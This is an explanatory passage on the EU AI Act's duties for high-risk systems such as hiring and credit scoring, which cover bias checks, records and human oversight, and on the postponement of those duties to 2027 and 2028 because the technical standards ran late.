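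The European Union's AI Act goes further by regulating how developers build a system as well as how they test it. Its high-risk category includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits. Developers of these systems must examine their training data for bias, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. If a system keeps learning after its release, they must also limit the risk that biased outputs will feed back into it.

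These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online guide updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit. For AI built into regulated products, which can include medical devices, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

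The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. A developer that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law, but the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the others. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes mostly gave the EU more time. The postponement leaves people whom these systems already score without the Act's protections for 16 more months in hiring and lending, and for 12 more months where the system is part of a regulated product.
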